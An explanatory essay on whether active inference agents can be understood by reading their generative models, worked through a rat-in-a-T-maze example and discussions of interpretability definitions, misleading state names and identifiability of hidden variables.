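# Can active inference agents be understood by inspecting their generative models?

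## How an active inference agent with an explicit model works

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of how the world produces its observations. It uses this model to infer the state of the world from its observations and to predict the results of each plan it might follow. It then tends to choose the plan whose predicted results best match its preferences and give it the most information. The theory began in neuroscience as an account of the brain, and researchers now also use it to build artificial agents.

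This model, called a generative model, is a joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and actions. A hidden state is anything the agent cannot observe and has to infer. The model is explicit if its designers store the variables, their dependencies and their probabilities as separate parts that anyone can look up. Advocates such as Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, hold that people can then read the agent's reasons directly from the model. Some of the vocabulary sounds more psychological than it is. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines a "belief" as only a probability distribution and "surprise" as the negative logarithm of a probability, which doesn't imply that the agent feels surprised.

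The idea that perception is unconscious inference goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Kenny (2025) traces its later development in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*. Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators realised that approximate Bayesian inference optimises a quantity with the same mathematical form as Helmholtz free energy, a measure of the energy a system has available to do work. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea from perception to action. Friston grounds active inference in the free-energy principle, a claim about the physics of any system that persists over time. Kenny argues that an engineer can do without the principle, and nothing below depends on it. This section uses a version that treats the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which time moves in steps,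 the agent cannot observe the state directly, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

### A maze in five tables

The field's usual teaching example is a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat starts at the centre, where the two arms meet the stem. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. A card at the foot of the stem points left or right, and it points to the cheese 90% of the time. The rat has two moves, but once it enters an arm, it stays there, with the cheese or the shock, until the trial ends. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) simulated a closely related maze with a 95% reliable cue.

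The two hidden variables are the rat's location (centre, cue, left arm or right arm) and the side the cheese is on (left or right). Together they make eight joint states, the same number as in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021). The rat sees at once where it is, so its location is hidden only in a technical sense, and the real unknown is which side the cheese is on.

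By convention the numbers go into tables named with single letters. **D** holds the initial beliefs: the rat is at the centre with probability 1, and the cheese is on the left with probability 0.5. **A**, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each state:

| Location | If the cheese is on the left | If the cheese is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | nothing: 1 | nothing: 1 |
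| Cue | card points left: 0.9; right: 0.1 | card points left: 0.1; right: 0.9 |
| Left arm | cheese: 1 | shock: 1 |
| Right arm | shock: 1 | cheese: 1 |

**B** holds the transition probabilities. A move from the centre or the cue location takes the rat to its chosen destination with probability 1. Once in an arm, the rat stays there whatever move it chooses. The cheese stays on the same side throughout a trial.

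**C** holds the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes. This distribution takes the place of the reward in reinforcement learning, and *Generalised free energy and active inference* equates reward with the logarithm of an outcome's probability. The rat's log preferences are +2 for cheese, −2 for shock and 0 for everything else, including the card. The difference of four makes cheese about 55 times as probable as shock in this distribution. The agent treats the outcomes it wants as the ones it expects, and acts to bring them about.

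**E** holds the agent's habits, meaning how probable each plan is before the agent has scored any of them. A designer can write E by hand, or the agent can learn it. In *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016), the agent forms habits by observing its own goal-directed behaviour. The rat has no habits, so all its plans start out equally probable.

*Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* sorts these parts into two groups. A, B and D describe the world, while C, E and a further number, the precision, describe what the agent values. The precision sets how strongly the agent favours a better plan over a worse one, and it is 1 for the rat.

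In software, the tables are separate objects. In *Tutorial 1*, Heins builds an agent by hand from arrays called A, B, C and D. The library described in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* takes the model's components as arguments. Only A and B are mandatory, so an agent can run with preferences or habits that nobody deliberately chose.

### The factor graph

Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of any complete history of the maze. Write *l* for location, *o* for observation and *a* for action, with a number for the time step:

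p(side, l₀, l₁, l₂, o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂) = D(side) · D(l₀) · B(l₁ | l₀, a₁) · A(o₁ | l₁, side) · B(l₂ | l₁, a₂) · A(o₂ | l₂, side)

A factor graph is a picture of a product like this one. In Da Costa and colleagues' style, each variable is a circle, each factor is a square, and a line joins a circle to a square when the variable appears in that factor. The graph for the maze has six squares. The circle for "side" is joined to three of them: its own entry in D and both copies of A.

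The missing lines represent assumptions, just as the drawn ones do. No square joins o₁ directly to o₂, so the card is related to what the rat finds in the arm only through which side the cheese is on. The rat also cannot move the cheese, because no square lets an action change the side. Someone who knows the real maze can check each of these assumptions without running the agent.

Preferences and habits are harder to find in the diagram. They do not appear in the product above, but enter through the probability of each plan. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) keeps the preference distribution separate from the generative model, while Da Costa and colleagues count preferences as part of it. An ordinary factor graph also leaves out the quantity that the agent minimises, which is a more serious gap for anyone who hopes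 to understand an agent from its diagram. Koudahl, van de Laar and de Vries (2023) complain about this omission in *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I*, and extend the notation to include the missing quantity.

### Variational free energy: what the rat infers

Suppose the rat has gone to the cue and the card points left. The rat then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about where the cheese is. The probability that the cheese is on the left and the card points left is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the cheese is on the right and the card points left is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives a posterior belief of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

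Active inference reaches the same answer by minimising a quantity, the variational free energy, over candidate beliefs *q*:

F(q) = Σₛ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

With the card pointing left, a rat that kept its old belief of 0.5 and 0.5 would have F = 1.204. A rat that became certain of the left would have F = 0.799. The belief 0.9 and 0.1 gives F = 0.693, the lowest value possible. This minimum equals −ln 0.5, the surprise of seeing the card point left. In general, F equals the surprise plus a penalty for the distance between *q* and the true posterior, and the penalty is zero when the two are equal.

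Da Costa and colleagues also split F into complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from where it started, here 0.368. Accuracy measures how well the belief accounts for the observation, here −0.325. Subtracting gives 0.693 again. A model with eight states doesn't need F, because Bayes' rule gives the posterior in one line. F matters in larger models, where the agent has to use an approximate posterior.

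### Expected free energy: how the rat ranks its plans

For the future there are no observations yet, so the agent scores each plan π by what it predicts. The score is the expected free energy, and lower is better:

G(π) = − (expected information gain about hidden states) − (expected log preference of the outcomes)

A softmax function, which exponentiates scores and rescales them to sum to one, then turns the scores into probabilities:

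P(π) = softmax( ln E(π) − precision × G(π) )

In this example, the rat has three plans: go to the cue and then enter the arm the card points to, immediately enter the left arm, or immediately enter the right arm.

Under the cue plan, the rat first visits the card, which has a log preference of 0. It then enters the arm that the card indicates and finds cheese with probability 0.9, so the expected log preference is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. The rat starts with ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which side the cheese is on. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.693 nats is one bit, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The card removes 0.368 nats of the uncertainty. Finding cheese or a shock in the arm reveals the side and removes the remaining 0.325. The total information gain is therefore 0.693 nats, and G = −(1.6 + 0.693) = −2.293.

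If the rat enters an arm immediately, it finds cheese or shock with equal probability, so the expected log preference is 0. It is also 0 for the second step, when the rat is still in the arm with whatever it found. The outcome fully reveals which side the cheese is on, which provides 0.693 nats of information. The second step adds no more, so G = −0.693.

| Plan | Expected log preference | Information (nats) | G | Probability |
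|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, then follow the card | 1.6 | 0.693 | −2.293 | 0.71 |
| Left arm at once | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.14 |
| Right arm at once | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.14 |

The agent exponentiates −G to get a weight for each plan, then divides each weight by the total to get a probability. The cue plan has a weight of 9.9 and each of the two arms has a weight of 2, so the cue plan's probability is 9.9/13.9, or 0.71.

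G can also be written as ambiguity plus risk, a second standard form that van Oostrum and colleagues prove equal to the first. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observations even if the rat knew the state. Risk is the distance between the outcomes the rat predicts and the outcomes it prefers. In the maze only the card is ambiguous, by 0.325 nats, which counts against the cue plan. But the cue plan's risk is lower by 1.925 nats, so its G is still lower by 1.6, as before. The first form suggests that the rat is indifferent between the plans as far as information goes, while the second suggests that it visits the cue despite the card's ambiguity. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who reports an agent's reasons from the terms of G should also report which terms they used.

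Not everyone accepts that G is the right score. Koudahl and colleagues note that an agent does not systematically seek information if it plans by minimising ordinary variational free energy, with its goals written in as a target distribution. Designers get that behaviour by adding an information term, which Koudahl and colleagues regard as just summing two objectives that control engineers already knew. Kenny replaces expected free energy with a single divergence that covers both perception and action. A reader has to know which of these scores an agent computes to predict its behaviour from its tables.

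### Curiosity in the maze

The rat goes to the card first because the card's information raises its chance of cheese from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer would probably call the rat curious, but the written model is enough to show that curiosity doesn't explain its choice. All three plans yield 0.693 nats of information, so the information term in G favors none of them. The rat still goes to the card with probability 0.71 when that term is deleted, but if the preference term is deleted instead, the three plans tie at one third each. If anything, a rat that wanted to know the answer as soon as possible would run into an arm, which reveals everything on the first move, while the card reveals about half.

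The model also yields a prediction that someone could test by changing one number. If *r* is the reliability of the card, from 0.5 to 1, the expected log preference of the cue plan is 4r − 2, the information cancels, and the probability of visiting the cue first is

P(cue first) = e^(4r−2) / (e^(4r−2) + 2)

At r = 0.6, the expected preference falls to 0.4 and the probability to about 0.43. At r = 0.5, where the card is useless, the probability is one third. A fall alone would not refute the curiosity explanation, since a less reliable card also carries less information. The size of the fall is stronger evidence. Setting every log preference to zero would be a sharper test, because the rat should then stop favoring the cue entirely.

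All this depends on how the rat plans. The figure of 1.6 requires a planner that can choose its second move after seeing the card. Many active inference agents instead choose among fixed sequences of actions, such as "cue, then left". A fixed sequence cannot use what the card shows, so its expected log preference is 0 whichever arm it ends in. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, a purely goal-directed agent skips the cue and goes straight to an arm. That may be right for an agent with fixed plans, but it is wrong for one that can choose an arm after seeing the card.

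With fixed sequences of moves, only the information term can make the plans' scores differ. In this maze it does not, so "cue, then left", "cue, then right", "left" and "right" all score −0.693, and the rat visits the cue half the time only because half the listed plans start there. In other versions of the maze, the information term does separate the plans. Friston and colleagues describe a simple agent that picks the informative option because every option has the same expected payoff. They contrast it with their "sophisticated" agent, which works out what it would believe, and therefore do, after each possible observation. When they made the cue location mildly unpleasant, the agent that looked two moves ahead in this way kept visiting the cue until it had learned where the reward was, while the agent that looked one move ahead stayed at the start and learned nothing.

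van Oostrum and colleagues work through a maze with fixed sequences, a perfectly reliable cue and arms that pay out as expected 98% of the time. Their agent has sixteen two-move plans. Adding up their published probabilities, it goes to the cue first with probability 0.30, to each arm with 0.27 and stays at the centre with 0.15. If their preference values of 3, 2 and 1 are read as log preferences, which reproduces the published figures closely, the expected preference is the same everywhere and the cue leads on information alone. That rat is curious. Its most probable single plan is to visit the cue twice, although it replans after each move and then goes for the reward.

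Their worked example also contains a small discrepancy. Under the transition table, the agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. Its second move therefore changes nothing once it has entered the right arm, and the four plans that begin with that move should have equal probabilities. The published values instead range from 0.041 to 0.083, which fits a maze where the agent can leave the arm. A reader can find this discrepancy by hand by comparing the written tables with the published output, but not by observing the agent's behaviour on one trial.

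Other settings outside A, B, C and D also affect the rat:

- **Habits.** If E gave the left arm a prior of 0.8 and the other two plans 0.1 each, the rat would go left with probability 0.57 and to the cue with only 0.35, though every score in the table above would be the same.
- **Precision.** Doubling it to 2 would raise the probability of the cue plan from 0.71 to 0.92.
- **The list of plans.** Allowing the rat to sit at the centre for both moves adds a plan with G = 0, and the cue plan drops to 0.66.
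- **The rule for choosing.** van Oostrum and colleagues let the agent sample a plan at random according to the probabilities. Friston and colleagues had theirs take the most probable action every time. Under that rule the rat would visit the cue on every trial at a reliability of 0.9 and on every trial at 0.6, and the predicted drop from 0.71 to 0.43 would never show in its behaviour.

### What a person writes and what the agent learns

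So far, a person has written everything in the rat's model. Designers can also let the agent learn parts of its model. It matters a good deal which parts it learns, because a model can have one layer that people wrote and another that the agent learned.

The probabilities are the easiest part of the model for the agent to learn. The agent keeps a count for each entry in a table and adds to it after each trial, in proportion to how strongly it believes that the corresponding state occurred. The probability is the count divided by the total. Suppose the rat starts with a count of one for each side in D, and the cheese is on the left in the first two trials. The counts are now three and one, so the rat begins the third trial with a belief of 0.75 that the cheese is on the left. Going straight to the left arm now has an expected log preference of 1 on each of two steps, or 2 in total, compared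 with 1.6 for the cue plan, so it becomes the most likely choice, with probability 0.59. The simulated rat in *Sophisticated Inference* made the same switch at trial 16 of 32. This kind of learning is fairly easy to follow because the rows and columns keep their names while the numbers change.

The state "cheese on the left" has that name because a person gave it one. An agent could instead start with two unlabelled values and learn from experience which observations go with each. Its predictions might be just as good, but nothing in the numbers would mark one value as "left", and swapping the two values throughout the tables wouldn't change any prediction. Someone would have to work out afterwards what each value stood for.

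The agent can also revise its model's structure, which consists of which variables exist, how many values each has, and which depend on which. It can prune states or parameters that the data do not support, or add new ones. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the agent infers the current state at every step, adjusts its probabilities more slowly, and revises its structure most slowly of all. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) expands the model by giving the transitions between states their own random variables, called paths, only some of which the agent can control.

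The same action in two mazes that look alike can have opposite explanations if the models differ in structure. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also use a maze with cheese, a shock, final arms and even odds, and their agent also goes to the cue first. But their model has no variable for which side the cheese is on, so entering an arm cannot reveal it. Both arms lead to the same hidden state, in which cheese and shock are equally likely, and only the cue leads to states that differ. In that model, entering an arm yields no information and visiting the cue yields one bit. Because the agent looks only one step ahead, it cannot take into account the cheese that the cue would help it find, and it visits the cue only for the information.

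## What advocates claim, and what "interpretable" can mean

Someone who only watched these two rats would probably explain their visits to the cue the same way, and would need the written models to tell the rats apart. Advocates of active inference think explicit models give people this advantage in general, and some think this solves the problem of explaining what an AI system does.

### The claim and its sources

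Albarracin and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim, that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem" at one level, because people then have direct access to the agent's beliefs and the way it updates them. Designers label the factors in the model, so a reader can see from its structure what each one contributes. Albarracin and colleagues describe neural networks, by contrast, as black boxes that mostly fail to represent their own uncertainty.

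Part of their support comes from neuroscience, where researchers use active inference models to explain behaviour and neural activity in terms of underlying beliefs. A neuroscientist's model of a person is a hypothesis, and the person's brain may work differently. Artificial agents are easier in one respect, because an agent's model is part of its software and nobody has to guess which model it has. However, the rest of the software may not use the model as written.

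The claim also applies only to readers who are "fluent" in the operation of such models. The rat, for example, is most likely to go to the card first, because of what the card lets it do next. But its tables give the card a log preference of 0, which a newcomer could easily take to mean that the rat will ignore it. When Albarracin and colleagues explain why explanations matter, they mention people such as patients who want to understand a diagnosis, few of whom have this fluency.

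Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) make a related claim about auditing in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. They argue that because explicit models divide the world into discrete states, people can query them directly and examine their inferences afterwards, which may help to identify and measure bias. But they add that a system built on data that encode discrimination will be unfair whatever technology its builders use, so they look to regulation and social policy for much of the remedy.

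The most recent restatement comes from Wilson and colleagues, who borrow their definition from the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of action. They call a system explainable if an observer can explain its action as caused by its mental states and its understanding of the world. In their example, a person turns on the light to get to the fridge because the person wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen. In an active inference agent, posterior beliefs take the place of the person's belief and prior preferences take the place of the desire. An observer can then follow the agent as it updates its beliefs, scores its plans by expected free energy, selects a plan and acts.

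They say this gives two kinds of transparency. Mechanistic transparency means that every internal variable has a defined role in the probability calculation. Semantic transparency means that people can interpret the agent's states as resembling beliefs and its preferences as resembling desires. Semantic transparency is limited, because a reader can know that a list of numbers is a belief about a hidden state without knowing what the state is. Wilson and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they say explainability improves further when each state variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment. Active inference alone does not guarantee that correspondence, which depends on how someone builds the model.

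Advocates also argue that when an agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is a mistaken belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption in the model, because the decision mechanism always minimises expected free energy. If true, this would make debugging much easier. However, the rat's choices also shifted when its precision doubled and when its list of plans grew, although its beliefs and preferences stayed the same. An engineer who checked only its beliefs, preferences and model of the maze would not find the cause of either change.

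Albarracin and colleagues also claim that an agent can infer its own states of mind and report them, perhaps using a language model to put them into words. This claim needs its own evidence, because an agent's tables could be perfectly readable while its reports about them were wrong.

Many of these advocates had a commercial interest in the claim. Albarracin and all six co-authors gave VERSES as an affiliation on the 2023 paper, as did all twenty contributors to *Designing Ecosystems*. VERSES AI developed active inference systems, including AXIOM, and Friston was its chief scientist. VERSES AI (2026) announced on 18 June that it intended to discontinue its AI research and development. The 2026 restatement lists no VERSES affiliation, though Albarracin and Friston are among its authors. The commercial interest is a reason to want tests by outsiders, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

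### An experiment that plots an agent's parameters

The 2023 paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. The worked example in the 2026 paper measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe, not whether anyone understood the agent. Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024) come closer to testing this in *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, and they present their results as a step towards explainable decision-making. None of the three lists VERSES as an affiliation.

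Their agent combines two ways of choosing an action. One plans ahead using expected free energy. The other looks up the current state in a table of actions that the agent has learned from experience, and does no planning at all. A number β, between 0 and 1, sets the mix:

P(action | state) ∝ P_experience^(1−β) × P_planning^β

β starts at 0.5 in every state. It then moves towards whichever method is more decided, meaning the one whose probabilities are more concentrated on a few actions.

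Another number, Γ, which Paul and colleagues call risk, controls what the agent learns from experience. It is 0.9 at the start position and after any dangerous move. Otherwise it falls towards zero, and it falls faster if the agent reaches its goal sooner. The agent multiplies the credit for its recent actions by 1 − 2Γ, so it becomes less likely to repeat them when Γ is 0.9 (a multiplier of −0.8) and more likely to when Γ is 0 (a multiplier of 1).

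The agent first spent 300 episodes in an easy grid, where the shortest route to the goal had four steps. The experimenters then moved it to a maze with 900 positions and a shortest route of 47 steps. An agent moving at random would need about 9,000 steps to solve this maze. Γ fell quickly towards zero in the easy grid and rose sharply when the maze changed. β stayed higher in an agent that could plan 50 steps ahead than in agents that could plan 25 or 5, but it never rose above 0.5. The experimenters conclude from this that the agent came to rely on experience, while planning helped it to learn faster. In a second task, an agent that learned only from experience had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Γ also rose in this task when the experimenters halved the permitted range of movement after 100 episodes.

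The plot of β is better evidence for the advocates than the plot of Γ, because someone who watched the agent walk through the maze could not easily tell how far it was planning and how far it was repeating what had worked before. Γ falls sooner when the agent reaches the goal sooner, so a plot of episode length would carry much of the same information. The experimenters also knew in advance when the maze would change. A harder test would be to give the plots to people who did not know, and ask them when and how the maze had changed.

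Both parameters are easy to misread. "Risk" here is a number that controls learning, but someone fluent in active inference could mistake it for the risk term in expected free energy. β could be mistaken for a measure of each method's share of the decision. Suppose there are two actions, the planner gives one of them a probability of 0.99, the experience table gives it 0.4, and β is 0.3. The formula then gives that action a probability of about 0.75, so the agent usually does what the planner favours, even though a β of 0.3 gives experience more weight. The mismatch would not last, because the update rule would raise β on later visits, but anyone who inspected β at that moment could be misled.

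The study leaves the central claim mostly untested. Advocates say people can read an agent's beliefs about hidden states, but this agent always knew exactly where it was, so it had no hidden state to infer. Paul and colleagues did not ask anyone else to interpret the plots. They also left a systematic comparison with agents that use neural networks to future work.

### Several meanings of "interpretable"

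These papers use "explainable", "auditable" and "interpretable" for several different properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Anyone who makes such a claim, he argued, should fix a definition first. He was writing mainly about systems that learn to predict labels from examples, but his definitions carry over to agents fairly well. He distinguished three ways in which a model can be transparent:

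- **Simulatability.** A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the learning algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The rat does well on all three. A person can calculate its choice by hand, every row of its tables has a plain meaning, and it learns by counting.

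Simulatability depends on both the size of a model and the amount of calculation it needs, and Lipton points out that these can grow at different rates. A decision tree may be huge while the path to any one answer is short. An active inference agent can have small tables but need a lot of calculation to plan. With four actions, it has 16 possible two-move plans and 1,048,576 possible ten-move plans, although its tables are the same size in both cases. A reader could know every entry in the tables and still be unable to work out what the agent will do.

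Decomposability can fail even when every part of a model has a name. Lipton's example is a model that predicts flu from whether a person has been vaccinated. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The label "vaccination" is correct in either case, but the meaning of the weight changes. Likewise, the move to the cue has the same name in both mazes, but it is more informative than entering an arm in one maze and not in the other.

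Later writers have changed the third definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses *algorithmic transparency* to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. This concerns how a model produces an answer, whereas the older definition concerns how it learned. The difference matters for active inference because an agent could learn by a well-understood rule and then choose its actions by an approximation that is hard to understand.

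Researchers also disagree about whether one kind of transparency implies the others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, says that a model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The rat with two unlabelled values for the cheese's position is a counterexample. A patient reader could calculate all its choices correctly without knowing which value meant "left", and so could not say what the rat believed about the world.

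Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision given after the fact that doesn't necessarily show how the system reached it. Examples include a written justification, a list of similar past cases, or a map of the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Such explanations can be useful, and they let people keep a powerful model that nobody can read, but they can also be plausible and wrong. In a system he describes, one model learned to play a game and another learned to explain its strategy by imitating explanations from human players. The second model could produce a sensible human explanation for a move that the first had chosen in a different way.

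Advocates claim transparency when they say that people can read the process that produced an action. Wilson and colleagues cite Lipton when they contrast their agents with neural networks that map observations straight to actions. But Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable just because of their type, and that a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same reasoning applies to generative models.

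### The argument in four premises

None of these papers sets out the argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The names of the hidden states say what the states stand for.
2. A person can take in the model at the size at which the agent uses it.
3. The agent computes its actions from the beliefs and preferences that people read.
4. Reading the model therefore lets people predict, correct and audit the agent's behaviour.

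The rat in the five-table maze satisfies all four. A person wrote the names, there are only eight joint states, and the tables and settings fully determine the probability of each plan. A reader can also correct it. An owner who wants the rat to visit the card less often can change the card's log preference from 0 to −1. This should lower the probability of the cue plan from 0.71 to about 0.48, which the owner can calculate before running the agent. The argument is sound for this rat, so the dispute is about how far it extends to agents that do useful work.

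The name of a hidden state is wrong if the agent's belief in that state does not track what the name describes. For example, a robot with a hidden state called "door locked" might work in a building where the caretaker turns off the corridor lights after locking up. The robot may have learned to assign that state a high probability whenever the corridor is dark. The label would look right in normal use, but someone could test it by turning off the lights while the door is unlocked. If the robot's belief in "door locked" still goes up, the name is misleading, and so is any explanation that uses it.

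Finding out whether a person can understand a model requires tests on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed. An experimenter could similarly show people an agent's tables and ask which plan the agent will favour and what it will do if the card becomes less reliable. If fluent readers with enough time did little better than chance, that would count against the premise. Success on a toy maze would not establish that the premise holds for a warehouse robot.

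An engineer can test the link between belief and action more directly by changing one of the agent's beliefs, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether its choices change as the written model predicts. If they do not, something else is producing the action, and the written model is only a post-hoc explanation. This could happen with the agent built by Paul and colleagues, which chooses entirely from its table of learned actions when β is 0. An observer could still calculate the expected free energy of each action and explain the choice by the agent's preferences, but that calculation would have played no part in the choice. Approximation is a more common problem. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference in probabilistic models brings severe computational problems, which is why designers use variational inference. A reader who applies Bayes' rule exactly to the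 tables may then arrive at a different belief from the agent's.

The last premise could fail even if the other three were true, because people may understand each part of a model and still predict its behaviour badly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's outputs on text and tables of data. Only two clearly did. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, helped only with tables of data. A method that explained by means of prototypes helped only when people had to predict how the output would change for an altered input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones worked, so people may also be poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them.

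The study did not test explicit generative models of the kind that active inference uses, so its result does not show that they would do as badly, but it does suggest how to test them. Two groups of people could predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations, one having seen only its past behaviour and the other having its model as well. If the second group did no better, that would cast doubt on the premise. None of the advocates' papers reports such a comparison.

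Auditing needs a different test, because a model can predict well and still be dangerous to use. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have received less aggressive treatment. The faulty entry would be easy to find in a readable model, but only someone who knew enough medicine would recognize it as a fault. To test auditors, an experimenter could plant errors of this kind in an agent's tables and count how many they catch.

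## Whether a state's name says what the state represents

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers called parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as a sign that the programs understood things or had goals. He called such names "wishful mnemonics." Paine (2009), in a review that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes them as names for what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy, which was to rename such a part "G0034" and then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out part of understanding.

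Renaming is also a good test of an active inference model. One of McDermott's targets was the semantic network, a diagram that links concepts by relations such as "happiness is a state of mind". *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, points out that the "happiness" node in such a network contained nothing but its name, so a reader who lost the name could not recover it. In the rat's model, if someone renamed "cheese on the left" to G0034, a reader could restore the name by finding in table A that the left arm gives cheese in that state. However, the reader would be relying on the names of the observations and locations. If someone scrambled those too, the tables would fit the maze and its mirror image equally well, so the reader couldn't tell which side was the left.

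The agent never uses the names, because the software looks up each state by its position in an array. Suppose someone swapped the names "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" without changing any numbers. After the card pointed left, the rat would still give the first state a probability of 0.9 and enter the left arm. A log of its beliefs would now show that it was 90% sure the cheese was on the right, even though it wanted cheese and went left. A reader would probably notice this mismatch, but other false names fit an agent's behaviour well enough that nobody would notice them.

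### A name that drifts

Consider an agent that decides whether its owner needs an umbrella. It has a hidden state named "raining", and it observes only whether the pavement is wet. Its table for "raining" starts with counts of 9 wet and 1 dry, so the agent expects the pavement to be wet with probability 0.9 when it is raining. The agent then sees a wet pavement 40 times and adds one to the wet count for "raining" each time. Rain wet the pavement 10 of those times, and sprinklers wet it the other 30.

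The counts are now 49 wet and 1 dry, and the probability has risen to 0.98. The state looks sharper because its ambiguity, in the sense used in expected free energy, has fallen from 0.325 nats to 0.098. Yet the name was right in only 10 of the 40 cases. Nobody could learn this from the table, because 40 rainy days would have produced the same counts. An agent that split each count between "raining" and "not raining" would drift in the same direction, but more slowly.

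An advocate could reply that the agent has a false belief about the weather, and that a readable model is useful because it lets people see such beliefs. This reply is fair if the agent can find out that it is wrong. Suppose that, before any drift, the agent assigns equal probability to rain and no rain, and assigns wet pavement a probability of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 otherwise. After seeing wet pavement, it gives rain a probability of 0.9. Suppose it can also look at the sky, and a clear sky has probability 0.05 in rain and 0.6 otherwise. Seeing a clear sky then lowers the probability of rain to 0.43. This agent can mistake a sprinkler for rain and correct itself. An agent that sees only the pavement always responds to rain and sprinklers in the same way, so "wet pavement" would be a better name for its state than "raining".

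### What data can and cannot settle

More data of the same kind would not help the umbrella agent. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its hidden variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Whether a change is harmless matters here because after some changes a person only has to find the right name for each state, while after others there is no right name to find.

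Reordering is the simplest case. An agent's K unlabelled states can be numbered in K! ways (K × (K−1) × … × 1), and all of these fit the data equally well. Two states have 2 numberings, and ten have 3,628,800. *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) describes this as K! symmetric areas in the likelihood, the function that scores how well each setting of a model fits the data. If an owner names the states of one trained agent and copies the names by position to a second, the second agent's names may all be wrong, even if the two agents behave identically.

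The numbering of states can also change during learning, which statisticians call label switching. Some methods draw many candidate models and average them. If rain is state 1 in half of the draws and state 2 in the other half, averaging probabilities of wet pavement of 0.98 and 0.10 gives 0.54 for both states, which describes neither. Software can realign the draws before averaging. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) recommends asking only about properties that do not depend on the numbering. For example, "the group with the largest variance" is well defined, so its parameters can be estimated, unlike those of "group 1". Likewise, "the state in which the pavement is usually wet" is a safe name because anyone can check it against the table, while "raining" adds a claim about the cause.

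Rotation causes a worse problem, and it affects agents whose hidden variables are continuous. Suppose the observations *x* depend on hidden variables *z* that are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1:

x = Wz + noise,  z ~ N(0, I)

Let R be any rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Define new hidden variables z′ = Rz and a new table of weights W′ = WRᵀ. Then

W′z′ = WRᵀRz = Wz

Cov(z′) = R I Rᵀ = I

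Suppose a model describes a scene with two independent Gaussian variables of variance 1, where z₁ is the position of a cup and z₂ is the brightness of a lamp. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A model that uses u and v predicts exactly the same observations, but no ordinary word describes either variable. For example, increasing u by 1 with v fixed moves the cup by 0.71 and brightens the lamp by 0.71. Every angle gives a different pair, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

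Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. A disentangled representation has a separate variable for each factor that varies in the world. Any two or more independent continuous variables can all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. For example, one can convert each variable to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A learner that sees only the observations therefore cannot tell the separate variables from the mixed ones unless it makes further assumptions about the world.

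They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. They left open the possibility that the task could be done, since the real world may have structure that a learner can exploit, but they asked researchers to state which assumptions and supervision their methods relied on.

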